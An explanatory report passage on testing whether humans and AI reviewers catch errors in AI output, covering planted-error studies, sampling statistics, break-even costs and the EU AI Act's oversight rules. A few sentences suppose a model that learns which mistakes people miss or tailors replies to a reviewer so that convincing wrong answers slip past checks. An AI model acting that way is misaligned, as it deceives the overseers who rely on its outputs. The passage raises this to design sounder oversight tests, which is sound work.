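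In tests of AI reviewers, the share of errors caught depended on which errors were planted, though people may find different errors hard. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system caught more of the planted errors as they became more blatant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. A good test should therefore include missing information as well as false statements. Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

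Planted errors can also put people on guard. Dong's experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores. Stating an error rate might also change how carefully people check. In a small experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked company figures in drafts by another AI. When Lijo told it that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft than when it knew the true rate, and it missed an error in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none. People may react less strongly, but researchers should at least tell every group the same thing about errors.

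Steering controls can also make planted errors much easier to expose than real ones. If researchers replace a right answer with a wrong one and a reviewer asks again, the AI may give the right answer, whereas it might repeat an error of its own. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the AI's own errors, or by instructing it to defend the planted answer, as the advisers did in the consultancy experiments.

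Even that may not match a model that has learned from people's approval which mistakes they miss, or that adapts its replies to a particular reviewer. For such models, researchers could also have a second team search for convincing wrong answers that survive reviewers' usual checks. This would measure how well the interface works against errors chosen to be hard to catch, but not how often such errors occur in normal use.

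Experts should also check a random sample of the real outputs that reviewers accepted. By Lijo's calculation, if the experts find no errors in 352 outputs, researchers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.85%. This estimate holds only if the experts can recognise the errors.

### When a control is useful without better detection

A control can be worth having even if it doesn't help people catch more errors. It may help them fix the errors they do catch, as when the cardiologists asked AMIE about a fabrication and it corrected itself. It may also save time. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people found an agent's errors faster with a new interface but were no more accurate.

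Some controls make people more willing to use a system. Dietvorst's participants made better forecasts largely because more of them chose to use a model that forecast better than they did. This benefit depends on the AI being good enough to justify more use, so designers should establish that first.

If a control saves time but lets more errors through, Lijo suggests calculating the cost of an error at which the two effects cancel out:

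break-even cost = time saved per task ÷ extra missed errors per task

A control that saves 18 minutes per task but adds three missed errors per hundred tasks saves 600 minutes for each additional missed error (18 ÷ 0.03). It is worth using if a missed error does less harm than losing 600 minutes of work. This could easily be true of a typo in an internal memo, but not of a wrong diagnosis or a false assurance that an AI system is safe.

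### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article does not specifically require controls for refining an answer or asking again.

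Article 14 of the AI Act addresses overreliance, which it calls automation bias, only by requiring that overseers can "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call this recognition of human fallibility vague and note that the Act names no other psychological bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since a general warning did not stop a faulty AI from misleading people in one of Vicente and Matute's experiments.

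These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules for uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, those rules now start in December 2027, and the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products start in August 2028.

Guidance is beginning to recommend more than making reviewers aware of automation bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines effective oversight by its positive effect on outcomes and recommends interfaces that stimulate critical thinking. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), lists "forced error" alongside awareness as an oversight measure. A draft European standard, published by DIN as *AI trustworthiness framework* (August 2026), has separate clauses on awareness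 of automation bias and testing for it.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways to assess oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that overseers know about automation bias and have a stop button. Or researchers can test whether overseers detect wrong outputs and intervene. Checklists take little effort, but an auditor using one can approve oversight that doesn't work. Tests require time and expertise, and their results may not apply to other settings. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result.

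A test should be the default for systems that can do serious harm, because overseers who know about automation bias could pass a checklist and still accept most wrong outputs. A small company that can't afford four groups and thousands of judgements could still plant a few dozen errors in its reviewers' ordinary work, which would be enough to show whether they miss most of them.
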